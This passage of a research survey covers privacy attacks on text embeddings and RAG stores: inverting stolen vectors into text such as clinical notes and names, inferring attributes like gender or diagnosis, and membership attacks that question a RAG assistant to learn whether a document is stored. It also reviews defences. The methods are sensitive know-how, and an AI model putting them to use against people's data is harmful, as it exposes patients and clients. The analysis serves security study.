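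It is less clear why some encoders leak more than others. In Elaasar and Lopes's test, exact-match rates rose with embedding length, from GTR-base (the shortest) to OpenAI's encoder (the longest). This fits the idea that longer embeddings preserve more wording, but the three models also differ in training data and design. On paraphrased instructions, GTR-base had a higher BLEU than mistral-embed (24.4 against 13.8) despite its shorter embeddings. Elaasar and Lopes therefore draw no conclusion about length. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Threat of Vec2Text to Dense Retrieval Systems*, Zhuang, Koopman and colleagues (2024) examined such design choices separately, including the number of dimensions and how an encoder combines its token vectors. According to the later reproduction study, they used a single dataset, so their findings may not carry over to other kinds of text.

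### Names without the sentence

For a hospital or a law firm, the exact-match rate can badly understate the damage. Morris and colleagues attacked clinical notes from MIMIC-III, a research database of hospital records, in which other researchers had replaced the removed patient names with invented ones. They cut each note to 32 tokens and kept only notes that contained a name. Vec2text recovered just 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names. Without the correction rounds, it recovered only 11% of the names. The attack was trained on Wikipedia, not medical text.

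If an attacker recovers a name from a hospital's store, that person was probably a patient there, and a roughly correct reconstruction of the rest of the sentence is enough to show why. In one of Elaasar and Lopes's examples, the attack on OpenAI's encoder turned a question about the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults into one about the disease's symptoms and treatment. Exact match counts this as a failure, although the reconstruction still reveals which disease the person was asking about. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* argues more generally that inexact reconstructions can leak information. Its attack seldom reproduced the wording of the Enron emails, but more than 80% of its reconstructions leaked something under the loose test described earlier.

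Much less is known about amounts, dates and doses. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure whether numbers were recovered correctly. In the clinical notes, vec2text did best on general medical words such as "arrived" and "transferred", and worst on detailed descriptions, which include the hour when staff took a patient off a ventilator. Names can also be recovered incorrectly. For example, "Rhona Arntson" came back as "Rhona Arpson".

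These errors are hard to spot because the reconstruction reads fluently whether or not its details are correct. In the Nabo Gass example, the guess with the wrong birthday and an invented birthplace already had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the target. An attacker who can run the encoder would know from this score that the guess was not exact, but not whether the error was in the date, the town or the punctuation.

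## How little does an attacker need to start with?

Recovery rates are highest when attackers have the exact encoder that produced the stolen vectors, unlimited use of it, and millions of texts to train on. Since 2024, researchers have built attacks that work without one or more of these, but recovery falls as more of them are removed. An attacker who has only the vectors can sometimes learn what a text is about, and occasionally a name or a date, but seldom its wording.

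### Unlimited use of the same encoder

If a store uses a public encoder, the only leaked data an attacker needs is the vectors, and vec2text mainly requires computing time. Elaasar and Lopes spent about 61 hours on five high-end graphics cards to train the attack for each of the two commercial encoders they tested, and 32 hours for GTR-base.

The attacker also has to know which encoder to train on. The length of the vectors narrows the choice but may not identify the encoder. For example, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and its older ada-002 produce vectors of the same length.

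*Embedding Inference Attack* describes how an outsider can identify a system's encoder without seeing any vectors. The system must search public documents, show users the passages it retrieves, and use an encoder that is among the attacker's candidates. The attacker runs each candidate over the same documents and rules out any that retrieves different passages from the system's for the same question. In a test with 13 open encoders and 7,433 computer-generated questions, 1,249 of the questions were each enough on their own to tell all the encoders apart when the system showed three passages per answer, and 4,547 were when it showed five.

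Operators can make this harder by discarding passages that match the question poorly. A strict cut-off reduced the number of useful questions from 1,249 to 194. It left search almost unchanged for some encoders, but recall fell from 54% to 2% for LaBSE, a multilingual encoder.

This method would not work on the hospital's letters, because the attacker has no copy of them to compare against. Services that answer questions from public sources are at greater risk. Their sensitive text is in the users' questions, which the system also turns into embeddings.

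### Why one encoder's vectors can stand in for another's

Attackers who cannot use the target encoder often substitute one of their own, even though different encoders give the same text very different vectors. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the vectors that encoders from different families gave to the same text and found an average cosine similarity of about zero.

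The arrangement of the vectors is much more similar across encoders than their coordinates are. Suppose encoder A places "lithium" at (1, 0), "aspirin" at (0.8, 0.6) and "invoice" at (0, 1), while encoder B places them at (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). The two vectors for "lithium" have a cosine similarity of 0, as if the words were unrelated. Within each encoder, however, the similarity is 0.8 between "lithium" and "aspirin", 0.6 between "aspirin" and "invoice", and 0 between "lithium" and "invoice". Encoder B's arrangement is encoder A's rotated by 90 degrees.

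Suppose A and B are two-dimensional embedding spaces, and B is a rotated copy of A. An attacker who learns that (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B both stand for "lithium" can work out the angle, undo the rotation for all of B's vectors, and read them with tools made for A. One pair is enough in two dimensions, provided that B is not also a mirror image of A. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and match only approximately, so the attacker normally needs many more pairs.

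Different retrieval encoders should arrange texts similarly, because developers train them for the same purpose, to put texts with similar meanings close together, and on much of the same web text. If two encoders both succeed, they must place roughly the same texts near each other.

### A small set of leaked pairs

A breach might expose some documents and their vectors but not the encoder, which may be a company's private model. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* tested this case in 2024 with 8,000 leaked pairs of text and vector and no queries to the target encoder. The attacker adds a layer that adjusts the output of a public encoder, then trains that layer on the pairs until the combined model imitates the hidden encoder. The attacker can then use the imitation to produce as many examples as needed to train a text generator.

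The researchers tested this on three encoders and three kinds of text. For OpenAI's ada-002, the ROUGE-L scores were 22 out of 100 on questions and answers from Wikipedia, 20 on film reviews and 13 on news. A generator trained directly on the leaked pairs scored 14, 11 and 6. The imitation helped, but the reconstructions still shared little wording with the originals. On clinical notes, the attack identified attributes such as age, sex and disease with 80% to 99% accuracy. These accuracies depend on how common each attribute is, since always guessing the most common answer can also score well.

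Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, needed at most 1,000 pairs. Their attacker trains a text generator once, using their own encoder and public text, which took three hours on one graphics card. They then run each leaked text through their own encoder, and so have two vectors for it: v from the target encoder and a from their own. The remaining step is to find a matrix W, a table of numbers that converts one kind of vector into the other, by making this total as small as possible:

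‖a₁ − v₁W‖² + ‖a₂ − v₂W‖² + … + ‖a_b − v_bW‖²

Each term is the squared distance between the attacker's own vector and the converted one, and b is the number of pairs. The problem can be solved directly, without training. Multiplying any stolen vector by W then gives a vector that the generator can turn into text.

With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN reached a ROUGE-L of 41 out of 100 on web text for both OpenAI encoders tested. Random vectors scored 7. The generator scored only 54 on vectors from the attacker's own encoder, which needed no conversion, so much of the error comes from the generator, and a better one would probably recover more.

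Chen and colleagues also describe a single leaked pair as enough for a partly successful attack, since it gave a ROUGE-L of about 10. This claim is weak. With one pair, the standard solution converts any stolen vector x into

xW = (x · v₁ / ‖v₁‖²) a₁

For any x, the result is a multiple of a₁, the vector for the one text the attacker already has. Only the result's length depends on the stolen text, so it gives the generator almost no information about that text. A score of 10 is also close to the 7 for random vectors. The conversion becomes useful with more pairs, and the score passed 20 with 30 of them.

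### No queries while the attack runs

In the masked-diffusion attack mentioned earlier, the attacker needs the target encoder only beforehand, to embed the training texts. Xiao trained each inversion model on two million texts and their embeddings. The model fills in a blanked-out text over several passes, so it can use the end of a sentence to settle the beginning, unlike a generator that writes from left to right and cannot revise earlier words.

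Vec2text sends a stream of slightly different guesses to the encoder, which a provider could in principle limit or detect. Xiao's attacker instead collects ordinary training data, perhaps months before the theft, and then works offline. This removes one of the defender's few chances to notice an attack on a public encoder. The attacker can use the same design for every encoder but must train a new model for each one.

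Xiao's headline result of 81.3% of tokens correct is probably accuracy during training, since his post lists it in a table of training details beside the number of training steps and the batch size. Accuracy on unseen texts could be lower.

### No training for the particular encoder

ZSinvert, the attack that exposed the gist of most of the Enron emails, works with any encoder that the attacker can query. *Embedding Inference Attack* explains that a general-purpose language model writes a rough candidate text, then repeatedly paraphrases and corrects it, while the attacker keeps the versions whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one. The attacker doesn't need to train an inversion model, because the language model can already write fluent text and the encoder's embeddings show whether that text is getting closer.

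*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of search with alignment. A language model generates candidates for the next word of the sentence. The attacker embeds each candidate with a local encoder and uses a rough linear conversion, like ALGEN's, to estimate where the target encoder would place it. The attacker then sends only the most promising candidates to the target encoder and uses the embeddings it returns to improve the conversion for the next word.

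Zero2Text starts with no leaked pairs of text and embedding, but it gets a new pair each time it queries the target encoder. It sent the encoder an average of 2,180 sentences per stolen text.

Kim and colleagues tested the attack on 200 web passages and 200 biomedical texts from PubMed. On embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it reached a ROUGE-L of about 26 out of 100 for both sets. As a rough floor, it scored 10 on PubMed vectors disrupted by random noise. One web passage introduced BACnet, a communication protocol for building automation and heating systems. The reconstruction named BACnet and its use in building automation but left out heating. It also called BACnet the most widely used protocol in the industry, which the passage did not say.

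Zero2Text did much better than the older attacks in this test. On the web passages, ALGEN scored about 14, vec2text about 8 and the 2024 transfer attack about 5. Kim and colleagues gave each older attack only 1,000 pairs, all from general web text. Vec2text normally trains on millions, and anyone who can send 2,180 queries to recover one text can probably gather a proper training set. The comparison therefore shows which attack does best when data is scarce, but not that Zero2Text is the greatest threat to a store that uses a public encoder.

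For a store of 100,000 chunks, Zero2Text would need about 218 million queries. The version of vec2text that Elaasar and Lopes used, with at most five corrections per text, would need about half a million, after training on nearly nine million passages. Zero2Text is therefore more of a danger to a few valuable records than to a whole store.

### Nothing but the vectors

The weakest attacker in these studies has stolen vectors but no matching texts, and doesn't know which encoder produced the vectors. Jha and colleagues designed vec2vec for this case. It translates the stolen vectors into the space of an encoder the attacker does have, using only their overall distribution.

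Vec2vec trains neural networks to translate in both directions between the two spaces. A separate network learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to produce vectors that this network classifies as real. With only this training, the translator could still turn the vector of a letter about lithium into a plausible vector for an invoice. The training therefore also requires that a vector return to its starting point after a round trip, and that two similar vectors stay similar after translation.

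The researchers trained translators on a million Wikipedia passages per encoder, with no passage shared between encoders. They then translated the vectors of new passages and checked whether each one landed nearest to the correct text among 8,192 candidates. Between encoders from different families, 82% to 100% of the translated vectors did. Random guessing would succeed about one time in 8,192.

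The method is fragile. Accuracy for one pair of encoders fell from 91% to zero when Jha and colleagues removed any one of the round-trip rule, the similarity rule, or the tuning of the training settings. Training is unstable even with all three, so they ran it several times and kept the best run.

The translation method also needs many vectors. With 10,000 from the unknown encoder, only 1% of translations were nearest to the right text, compared with 81% with 50,000 and 92% with a million. A small clinic's store might hold too few vectors, but a large hospital could reach 50,000 with 5,000 letters of ten chunks each.

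Accurate translation did not always reveal much about the text. Jha and colleagues labeled 800 tweets by topic, choosing for each tweet the one of 19 labels whose embedding was nearest to the tweet's translated vector. The labels were correct for 24% to 38% of tweets, about as often as with vectors taken directly from a known encoder.

They repeated this with clinical records and 2,673 disease descriptions, counting a success if any of the ten nearest descriptions applied to the patient. Translating between encoders from different families gave an average success rate of about 20%, roughly double the 9% without translation. An attacker who had the correct encoder, and so needed no translation, succeeded between 76% and 100% of the time.

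Jha and colleagues also ran ZSinvert on translated vectors from 50 Enron emails. For the best pairs of encoders, a language model judged that 80% of the reconstructions revealed something about the original. In one example, a notice that an expense report was ready for approval came back as a phrase about an upcoming expense statement. They call the reconstructions imperfect, and the examples preserve the subject more than the wording.

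### How strong is the evidence for a shared shape?

Jha and colleagues call their explanation the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which extends an earlier conjecture that sufficiently large vision models converge on the same internal representation. They propose that networks trained for the same purpose on the same kind of data converge so closely that someone can learn to translate between their representations without any matched examples.

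The nearest-text results are the best evidence for this, but they cover fewer independent cases than the number of encoders suggests. Three of the five text encoders in the main tests descend from Google's BERT, and their vectors were so alike that the nearest text was almost always correct without any translation. The more informative comparisons were between this group and the other two encoders, one built on T5 and one on RoBERTa. None of OpenAI's encoders was in this experiment, though ALGEN's results suggest that a simple linear conversion works reasonably well for them. *mini-vec2vec* (2025), a follow-up, also aligns spaces with linear transformations, which fits the idea that they differ largely in orientation.

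High cosine similarity is weaker evidence of a successful attack than it seems. Chen and colleagues report similarities above 0.9 between converted vectors and the attacker's own. But in one of Jha and colleagues' comparisons, an older matching method averaged 0.85 while almost never finding the right text. Some encoders probably place all texts in a narrow region, so even unrelated texts have similar vectors. Recovered words and nearest-text accuracy are better evidence because they are harder to achieve by accident.

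The shared shape is also less reliable outside everyday text. When Jha and colleagues used their Wikipedia-trained translators on clinical records, nearest-text accuracy between different model families ranged from 1% to 60%. For CLIP, an encoder trained partly on images, accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%, depending on the other encoder and the direction of translation.

Even the clinical test may have been easier than a real attack. The researchers trained both sides of the translator on Wikipedia, using a million Wikipedia vectors from the supposedly unknown encoder. A thief who stole a hospital's vector store would have only clinical vectors from that encoder, and would have to match them against texts that might cover quite different subjects. The test shows that a translator can work on a new kind of text, but not that a thief could train one from the hospital's vectors alone.

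### What the attacker still has to know

Attacks that drop one requirement add another. The results in the table use different texts and measures, so they show only roughly what each attack recovered.

| Attack | Aligned pairs | Queries to the target encoder | What the tests recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2text | Millions, made with the encoder | Before and during the attack | Up to 92% of 32-token texts exactly |
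| Masked diffusion | 2 million, made with the encoder | Before the attack only | Up to 81% of tokens, probably on training text |
| Transfer attack | 8,000 leaked | None | ROUGE-L of 13 to 22 for ada-002 |
| ALGEN | Up to 1,000 leaked | None | ROUGE-L of about 41 for OpenAI's encoders |
| ZSinvert | None | During the attack | Some information from over 80% of Enron emails |
| Zero2Text | None at the start | About 2,180 per text | ROUGE-L of about 26 for text-embedding-3-small |
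| vec2vec | None | None | Some information from up to 80% of Enron emails |

Leaked pairs of text and vector matter less than the papers' emphasis suggests. If the encoder is public, attackers can make their own pairs. If it is private, they need a leak that includes the text for some records but not others. Such leaks are probably uncommon, because most stores keep the text either beside every vector or elsewhere. Pairs matter much more when the owner has applied a secret transformation to the vectors, a defence discussed in a later section.

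The attacker usually needs to know the language of the texts, which is rarely secret. Jha and colleagues assume the attacker knows it. Chen and colleagues found that an attack trained on English recovered about half as much wording from French texts as one trained on French (a ROUGE-L of 12 against 23 for ada-002). Word overlap understates the leak because the English-trained attack often produces English. For example, it recovered a French definition of a carbon compound as a reasonable English paraphrase. Zero2Text generates only the basic characters used in English, so it could not spell many French or German words correctly.

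Subject matter is a more serious obstacle, especially for attacks that use leaked pairs. ALGEN scored a ROUGE-L of 41 on web text similar to its training data. On a different collection of web passages, it scored 24 for ada-002 even when all the training data matched, and 19 when the generator had learned from other text. The transfer attack lost little when its extra training text came from casual conversation, but its leaked pairs still came from the same collection as the target. Zero2Text is the best counterexample, since it did as well on biomedical texts as on general ones. However, a test of 400 short texts cannot show that this holds for every specialised field.

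Recovery of specific facts is also patchy. Chen and colleagues scored ALGEN's reconstructions on names and numbers, rewarding those recovered and penalising those invented. With an OpenAI encoder, the reconstructions scored 34 out of 100 for organisations, 14 for dates and 0 for times of day. An attacker could therefore learn which company a letter concerns but not when a meeting took place.

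## What can be inferred about a text without reconstructing it?

An attacker who cannot recover a hospital letter from its embedding may still be able to tell that the letter is psychiatric, that the patient is a woman, or who wrote it. Attribute inference needs much less information than inversion. By the count used earlier, a text of about 25 words takes some 480 bits to store, but a yes-or-no fact takes one bit and a choice among 100 authors takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6. Long texts also hinder attribute inference less than inversion. Inversion gets harder as more words share one vector, but a long letter may call the patient "she" dozens of times, and the attacker needs only the combined effect of those words on the embedding.

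Attackers can infer an attribute of a text from its embedding in two ways. They can embed texts whose attribute they already know and train a classifier on the resulting vectors. They can also avoid training a classifier by embedding a list of candidate values, such as the names of diagnoses, and picking the one with the highest cosine similarity to the stolen vector. Jha and colleagues used this second method on the tweets and clinical records described in the last section.

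### Authorship

In the founding study, *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, Song and Raghunathan (2020) took sentences from a collection of 14,000 books and gave the attacker 10 to 50 labelled sentences from each of 100 to 800 authors. The attacker's classifier then had to attribute new sentences, and succeeded if the right author was among its five best guesses. Random guessing would succeed 5% of the time with 100 authors and 0.6% with 800.

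The study also compared the attack on embeddings with a harder baseline than guessing, a neural network trained on the same few labelled sentences in plain text. The attack outperformed it in every setting. With the best encoders, the attack was 1.5 to 3 times as accurate as earlier methods of identifying authors by style and as attacks on other kinds of embedding. An embedding contains no information that the sentence lacks, but the encoder had already learned from 40 million sentences, so the attacker needed very few labels.

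Song and Raghunathan trained their best encoders to give neighbouring sentences in a book similar vectors. Neighbouring sentences nearly always have the same author, so this training also tends to group sentences by author. It may also group them by book, so the classifier could have been recognising characters and settings more than style.

Recent evidence supports that suspicion. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) tested 40 models on tasks that depend on writing style. One task was to find other texts by the same author, scored as 100 times the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct text. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a leading encoder for search, scored 35, while simple counts of short sequences of words and characters scored 51 and an encoder built to recognise authors scored 78. On the task of judging whether two passages with no subject matter in common had the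 same author, even the best model had an AUC of only 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing.

Current search encoders therefore probably reveal less about authorship than the encoders of 2020 did, but their embeddings still retain some information about style. In the same benchmark, classifiers trained on Qwen3's embeddings predicted features of grammar and wording correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. An attacker with labelled samples from a few suspects might identify the author more accurately than the retrieval score suggests.

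Song and Raghunathan ran two other attacks. One was the word-list inversion described earlier, which had F1 scores of 0.5 to 0.7. The other tested whether a text had been in the encoder's training data, not whether a document is in a store. Its true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by less than 0.1 for pairs of sentences and by about 0.3 for whole books with unusual wording.

Song and Raghunathan used adversarial training as a defence. While the encoder learns its normal task, a simulated attacker learns to extract the secret from its output, and the encoder is also trained to make that attacker fail. This cut inversion by 30% and authorship inference by 80%. Hiding authorship barely affected the embeddings' usefulness, but hiding the words themselves reduced it more. Usefulness was measured on four sentence-classification tasks, so the results do not show how the defence affects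 search. The defence also requires control over the encoder's training, which a hospital that buys embeddings from OpenAI does not have.

### Facts about people and cases

Zhu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Privacy Risks of Embeddings Induced by Large Language Models*, compared stored vectors with candidate values to infer attributes without labelled data. They trained GPT-2 models to invert three open encoders (SimCSE, BGE-Large and E5-Large) but reported attribute results only for BGE-Large vectors.

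They also tested a workaround for when the encoder's provider refuses to embed one-word inputs. A GPT-2 model reconstructs the text, and the attacker embeds the reconstruction and the candidates with their own encoder. The table gives accuracies when that second encoder was also BGE-Large. The GPT-2 models ranged from 355 million to 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

| Attribute | Source | Direct comparison | Via smallest GPT-2 | Via largest GPT-2 |
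|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Wikipedia biographies | 95.3% | 92.7% | 94.1% |
| Occupation | Wikipedia biographies | 95.0% | 91.3% | 92.2% |
| Birth date | Wikipedia biographies | 74.2% | 52.5% | 58.1% |
| Legal term | EU legal texts | 76.4% | 49.6% | 55.1% |
| Criminal charge | US criminal cases | 71.6% | 47.0% | 52.7% |
| Outcome of visit | Emergency-room notes | 53.8% | 50.5% | 50.4% |
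| Blood pressure | Emergency-room notes | 43.1% | 19.5% | 25.4% |

Attribute inference can work where inversion fails, most clearly in the criminal cases. These averaged 181 words, and the largest GPT-2 model recovered only about 32% of the words from the BGE-Large vectors. Direct comparison still picked the right charge in 72% of cases.

Larger attack models usually raised accuracy by a few points. The choice of second encoder could matter more. Using E5-Large as the second encoder raised accuracy on birth dates from 58.1% to 75.6%. Zhu and colleagues expected still larger attack models to give similar results, but they tested none above 10 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards.

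These accuracies are hard to interpret because the study gives no score for always guessing the most common value. Wikipedia has many biographies of Americans, so guessing "American" every time might do quite well on nationality. The opening of a biography also usually states the person's nationality and occupation. The result for the outcome of an emergency visit may be uninformative, since 53.8% would be little better than a coin toss if the only outcomes were admission and discharge. Birth dates are stronger evidence because few people share one, although the attacker only had to choose the date from a prepared list.

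### How much better than guessing?

A fair comparison uses the share of the gap between guessing and perfection that the attack closes. If a is the attack's accuracy and g is the accuracy of the best blind guess, the share is

(a − g) / (1 − g)

An attack that is right 90% of the time on an attribute that 90% of texts share has closed none of the gap.

In *DP-Forward*, Du, Yue and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on 20,000 film reviews to infer a film's genre from the embedding of a review. They report that it was right 68.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for always answering "action", the most common genre in the test.

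Two clinical studies from 2026 also allow this comparison. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) used a Llama model to summarise hospital discharge notes and averaged its vectors over all the tokens in each input. They tried to predict the patient's recorded race and gender from these averages, using test sets with equal numbers in each group. *Large language models enable prognostic stratification of cancer patients* tests what embeddings of cancer patients' notes contain. It reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies within each group, so always giving the same answer to a yes-or-no question scores 50%.

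| Attribute | Attack | Guessing | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, discharge notes | 99.7% | 50% | 99% |
| Liver metastases, colon cancer notes | 83% | 50% | 66% |
| Film genre, reviews | 68.7% | 27.6% | 57% |
| Sex, lung cancer notes | 76% | 50% | 52% |
| Sex, colon cancer notes | 69% | 50% | 38% |
| Race in five groups, discharge notes | 32% | 20% | 15% |

Race is the weakest result, but the embedding may have little to do with that. Liu and colleagues also trained a simple word-count classifier on doctors' summaries of the same hospital stays, and it identified race 33% of the time, about the same rate as with the vectors. Those summaries seldom mention race, so the classifier probably relied on indirect clues such as other illnesses, medication and social history.

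The discharge notes were up to 1,024 tokens long, eight times the length of the longest texts in the vec2text tests. A vector can therefore reveal a patient's gender even when the text is too long for current attacks to reconstruct well. This also matters legally, because Liu and colleagues cite European guidance on anonymisation that treats inference as a separate risk, alongside singling out a person and linking their records.

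Most of the direct evidence on search encoders is old, however. Song and Raghunathan attacked encoders that are now outdated, and BGE-Large dates from 2023. Liu and colleagues studied the internal states of a summarising model, which resemble a search encoder's output but come from different training. The attacks in the last section covered OpenAI's ada-002 and several newer open encoders, but few studies measure how well medical or demographic attributes can be inferred from the embeddings of current commercial encoders, compared with a proper baseline.

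### Properties of a whole collection

Someone who steals embeddings may care less about any single record than about the collection as a whole. They might want to know what share of a hospital's patients have a psychiatric diagnosis, or how many of a law firm's files concern one client. *QuanText* (2026) calls inferring such facts property inference and distinguishes it from attribute inference, which concerns a single record.

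A classifier that is nearly useless on one letter can be accurate about thousands, because its errors average out, as *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) explains. Suppose a classifier flags 60% of psychiatric letters and 40% of all others, and a fifth of the hospital's letters are psychiatric. A flagged letter then has only a 27% chance of being psychiatric, up from 20%. For the whole store, though, the flagged share f depends on the psychiatric share p:

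f = 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

If the classifier flags 44% of the letters, the estimate of p is 20%. With 10,000 letters, that estimate would typically be off by about 2.5 percentage points due to chance. With 100 letters, it would be off by about 25 points, and the attacker would learn almost nothing.

To know the 60% and 40% rates, the attacker needs labelled letters embedded in the same way as the stolen ones. A public encoder makes that easy, although the rates may differ at another hospital. Earlier research on property inference is mostly about trained classifiers, with less on generative models, so the case that vector stores are at risk rests largely on arguments like this one rather than on measured attacks.

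### Can a store hide what people search for?

Hiding an attribute that people search by damages the search. When a doctor searches a hospital's letters for "psychiatric", the store scores each letter by comparing its vector with the vector for that word. An attacker with the stolen vectors and the encoder can compute the same scores, and so sort the letters by diagnosis about as well as the hospital's own search.

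*When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this of embeddings in general. If each document is a mixture of topics, every topic has a central point in the embedding space, and each document lies between these points. With three topics, the documents lie in a triangle with one topic at each corner. A letter mostly about psychiatry with a little about kidney disease would lie near the psychiatric corner, so its position would reveal its subject. This happens even if the encoder has no information about the topics.

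Attributes that searchers don't use are easier to remove. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) tested linear erasure on summaries of Swiss court cases in German, French and Italian. This method makes the average vector the same for each language while changing the vectors as little as possible. After erasure, search found the matching summary in another language more often, because the vectors no longer grouped texts by language. The researchers caution that erasure might remove information that other tasks need.

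Linear erasure is weak protection because it stops only classifiers that draw a straight boundary between the groups. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), attackers identified a two-valued protected attribute 88.0% of the time before linear erasure and 84.5% after it. Stronger methods reduced this to about 54%, close to guessing, but also lowered accuracy on the intended task from 75.8% to 73.9%. That task was classification, so the effect on search could be different.

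The owner must also erase the attribute from every vector that someone could steal. Liu and colleagues adjusted their summarising model until the vector at the last token of the input predicted race no better than guessing, but the averaged vector from the same model still gave 32%. When they targeted the averaged vector directly, they could not get below about 31%.

Many attributes fall between the two extremes. Sex overlaps with the information needed to search cancer records, because a doctor would type words such as "ovarian" and "prostate", which reveal the patient's sex. Removing the shared features does less damage where the overlap is small. In *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models*, the researchers removed the few features that predictors of race and of cancer site both relied on from embeddings of pathology reports. The score for predicting cancer site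 changed by at most 1.1 percentage points in each of the three largest racial groups. The researchers left in place the features that only the race predictor used, so the test shows that cancer site can still be predicted after the removal, but not that race is hidden.

*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* adds noise to the parts of a vector that encode a chosen concept, which creates the same conflict between privacy and search whenever people search by that concept. Encryption can stop a thief from reading the vectors while still allowing search, although a server may still be able to infer categories from the access pattern.

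## Can an outsider tell whether a document is in the store?

Someone who has a copy of a document can often tell whether a RAG system's store contains it by asking the system about it and examining the answers. In the best published tests, attackers recognised more than 90% of the stored documents while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. At those rates, about half of their positive results would be wrong if only one in a hundred of the documents they tried was in the store.

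Inversion and attribute inference start from stolen vectors, but membership inference needs only a chat window. Mu and colleagues therefore classify it as an attack on the language model that writes the answers. A company could protect its vectors perfectly and still reveal whether a document is in the store.

### A store is not training data

Researchers first studied membership inference as a way to tell whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Models often fit their training examples more closely than new ones, so an attacker can look for unusual confidence. Song and Raghunathan's membership test on encoders was of this kind.

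Documents in a store leave no such trace, because the language model never trains on them. It reads retrieved passages to answer a question and retains nothing afterwards. In *Generating Is Believing*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind GEIA, ran four standard training-data attacks against RAG systems. The AUCs were between 0.49 and 0.58, close to guessing.

Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out that membership inference attacks on the training data of large language models usually fail, but that RAG puts the exact document in front of the model, where it can affect the answer directly. However, an operator can end a document's membership in a store by deleting it, which is much easier than removing a text's influence from a trained model.

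### What presence reveals

The attacker already has the document, so the harm comes from learning who else holds it. A family doctor's referral letter might contain little about a patient, but its presence in an addiction clinic's assistant would show that the patient went there. A manufacturer that found its unpublished price list in a competitor's assistant would know that someone had leaked it.

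*Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (Anderson, Amit and Goldsteen, 2024) suggests that a copyright owner could use membership inference in a legal case to show that someone had used a text without permission. A publisher is well placed to do this because it has the whole book and can test it chapter by chapter.

### Why the answers change

Suppose someone with a copy of the hospital's discharge letter asks the assistant about a detail in it, such as why the patient stopped taking lithium. If the letter is in the store, the system retrieves the relevant chunk and the model gives the right reason. If the letter is absent, the system retrieves other letters about lithium, and the model either guesses or replies that it does not know.

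Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Five Queries Are Enough* by running their attack with retrieval switched off, so that the model saw the attacker's questions but no documents. The AUC on three collections fell to between 0.48 and 0.52, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 with retrieval on. The signal therefore comes from the retrieved text, not the questions.

An attacker needs to get the target document retrieved and then get an answer that would differ without it. Retrieval is the easy part. When Naseh and colleagues compared four attacks, the attacker's questions retrieved a stored target at least 92% of the time in every setting. The published attacks differ mainly in how they use the answer to infer whether the document is in the store.

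### Three attacks from 2024

In the oldest attack, the attacker asks the system whether a given text is among the passages it has just retrieved. Anderson and colleagues assumed that the attacker sees only the reply and knows nothing about the encoder, the language model or the operator's instructions. In a stronger version, the attacker also sees the probability the model assigned to its answer and knows some documents in the store. The researchers used 10,000 exchanges from a medical advice service and 10,000 Enron emails. They put 8,000 of each into a store and kept the rest as non-members.

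This attack depends on the model reporting what it has been shown. Li and colleagues later measured AUCs of 0.76 to 0.85 for it. Naseh and colleagues reran it on a system that rewords each question before searching. The attack's accuracy was 73% to 81% with Llama 3.1 but mostly between 52% and 55% with the other models, barely better than guessing.

In Li and colleagues' own attack, S²MIA, the attacker submits part of a document and checks how closely the reply resembles the whole. They also check how confident the model was in its wording, which requires seeing the probabilities of the words. Across two collections of general-knowledge questions and five language models, the AUC was between 0.77 and 0.89. Without the probabilities, the AUC of one version of the attack fell from 0.89 to 0.75, so an ordinary user of a chat assistant would do noticeably worse than the full attack.

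The attack in *Mask-based Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) hides some of the words in a document and has the system fill them in. The more words the system gets right, the more likely the document is to be in the store. In Naseh and colleagues' tests, the attack's AUC was between 0.71 and 0.91, depending mostly on the language model.

All three attacks submit much of the document's own text together with an unusual task. Few real users do that, so a filter can detect many of these requests.

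### Questions an ordinary user might ask

Naseh and colleagues replaced the unusual tasks with plain yes-or-no questions about facts in the document. A commercial language model writes 30 questions from the attacker's copy, and another uses the same copy to write the answer key. The attacker asks the target system the questions and counts the correct answers. Each "I don't know" lowers the score, because Naseh and colleagues found it to be stronger evidence than a wrong answer that the document is not in the store.

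The attacker sees only the replies, but also needs some similar documents known to be outside the store to set a score threshold. Tests used 1,000 stored documents and 1,000 others from each of three public collections, NFCorpus (nutrition and medicine), TREC-COVID (the pandemic) and SCIDOCS (scientific abstracts). The AUC was between 0.93 and 0.995 with four open language models, even though the system reworded every question. At 1% false positives, the attack found between 26% and 91% of the stored documents. Preparing the questions and answer key cost under two cents per document.

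The attack wrongly flags an absent document when the store holds a similar one or when the model already knows the answers. It misses a stored document when the model misreads the passage or, rarely, when the rewording garbles the question. Documents of two or three lines contain too few facts for 30 questions, and generic documents contain too few distinctive facts.

### Cancelling out similar documents

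Similar documents make it harder to tell whether a particular one is in a real store. A hospital has hundreds of letters about lithium, and any of them may help the model give a plausible answer. *DCMI* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem with a comparison. The attacker asks the system whether the document's text is correct, then whether a copy with a few words changed to contradict the original is correct. If the original is in the store, the model tends to judge the original correct and the altered copy incorrect. If the store holds only related documents, they seldom contain enough detail to distinguish the two versions, and the model tends to judge both alike. Subtracting one result from the other leaves mostly the effect of the document itself.

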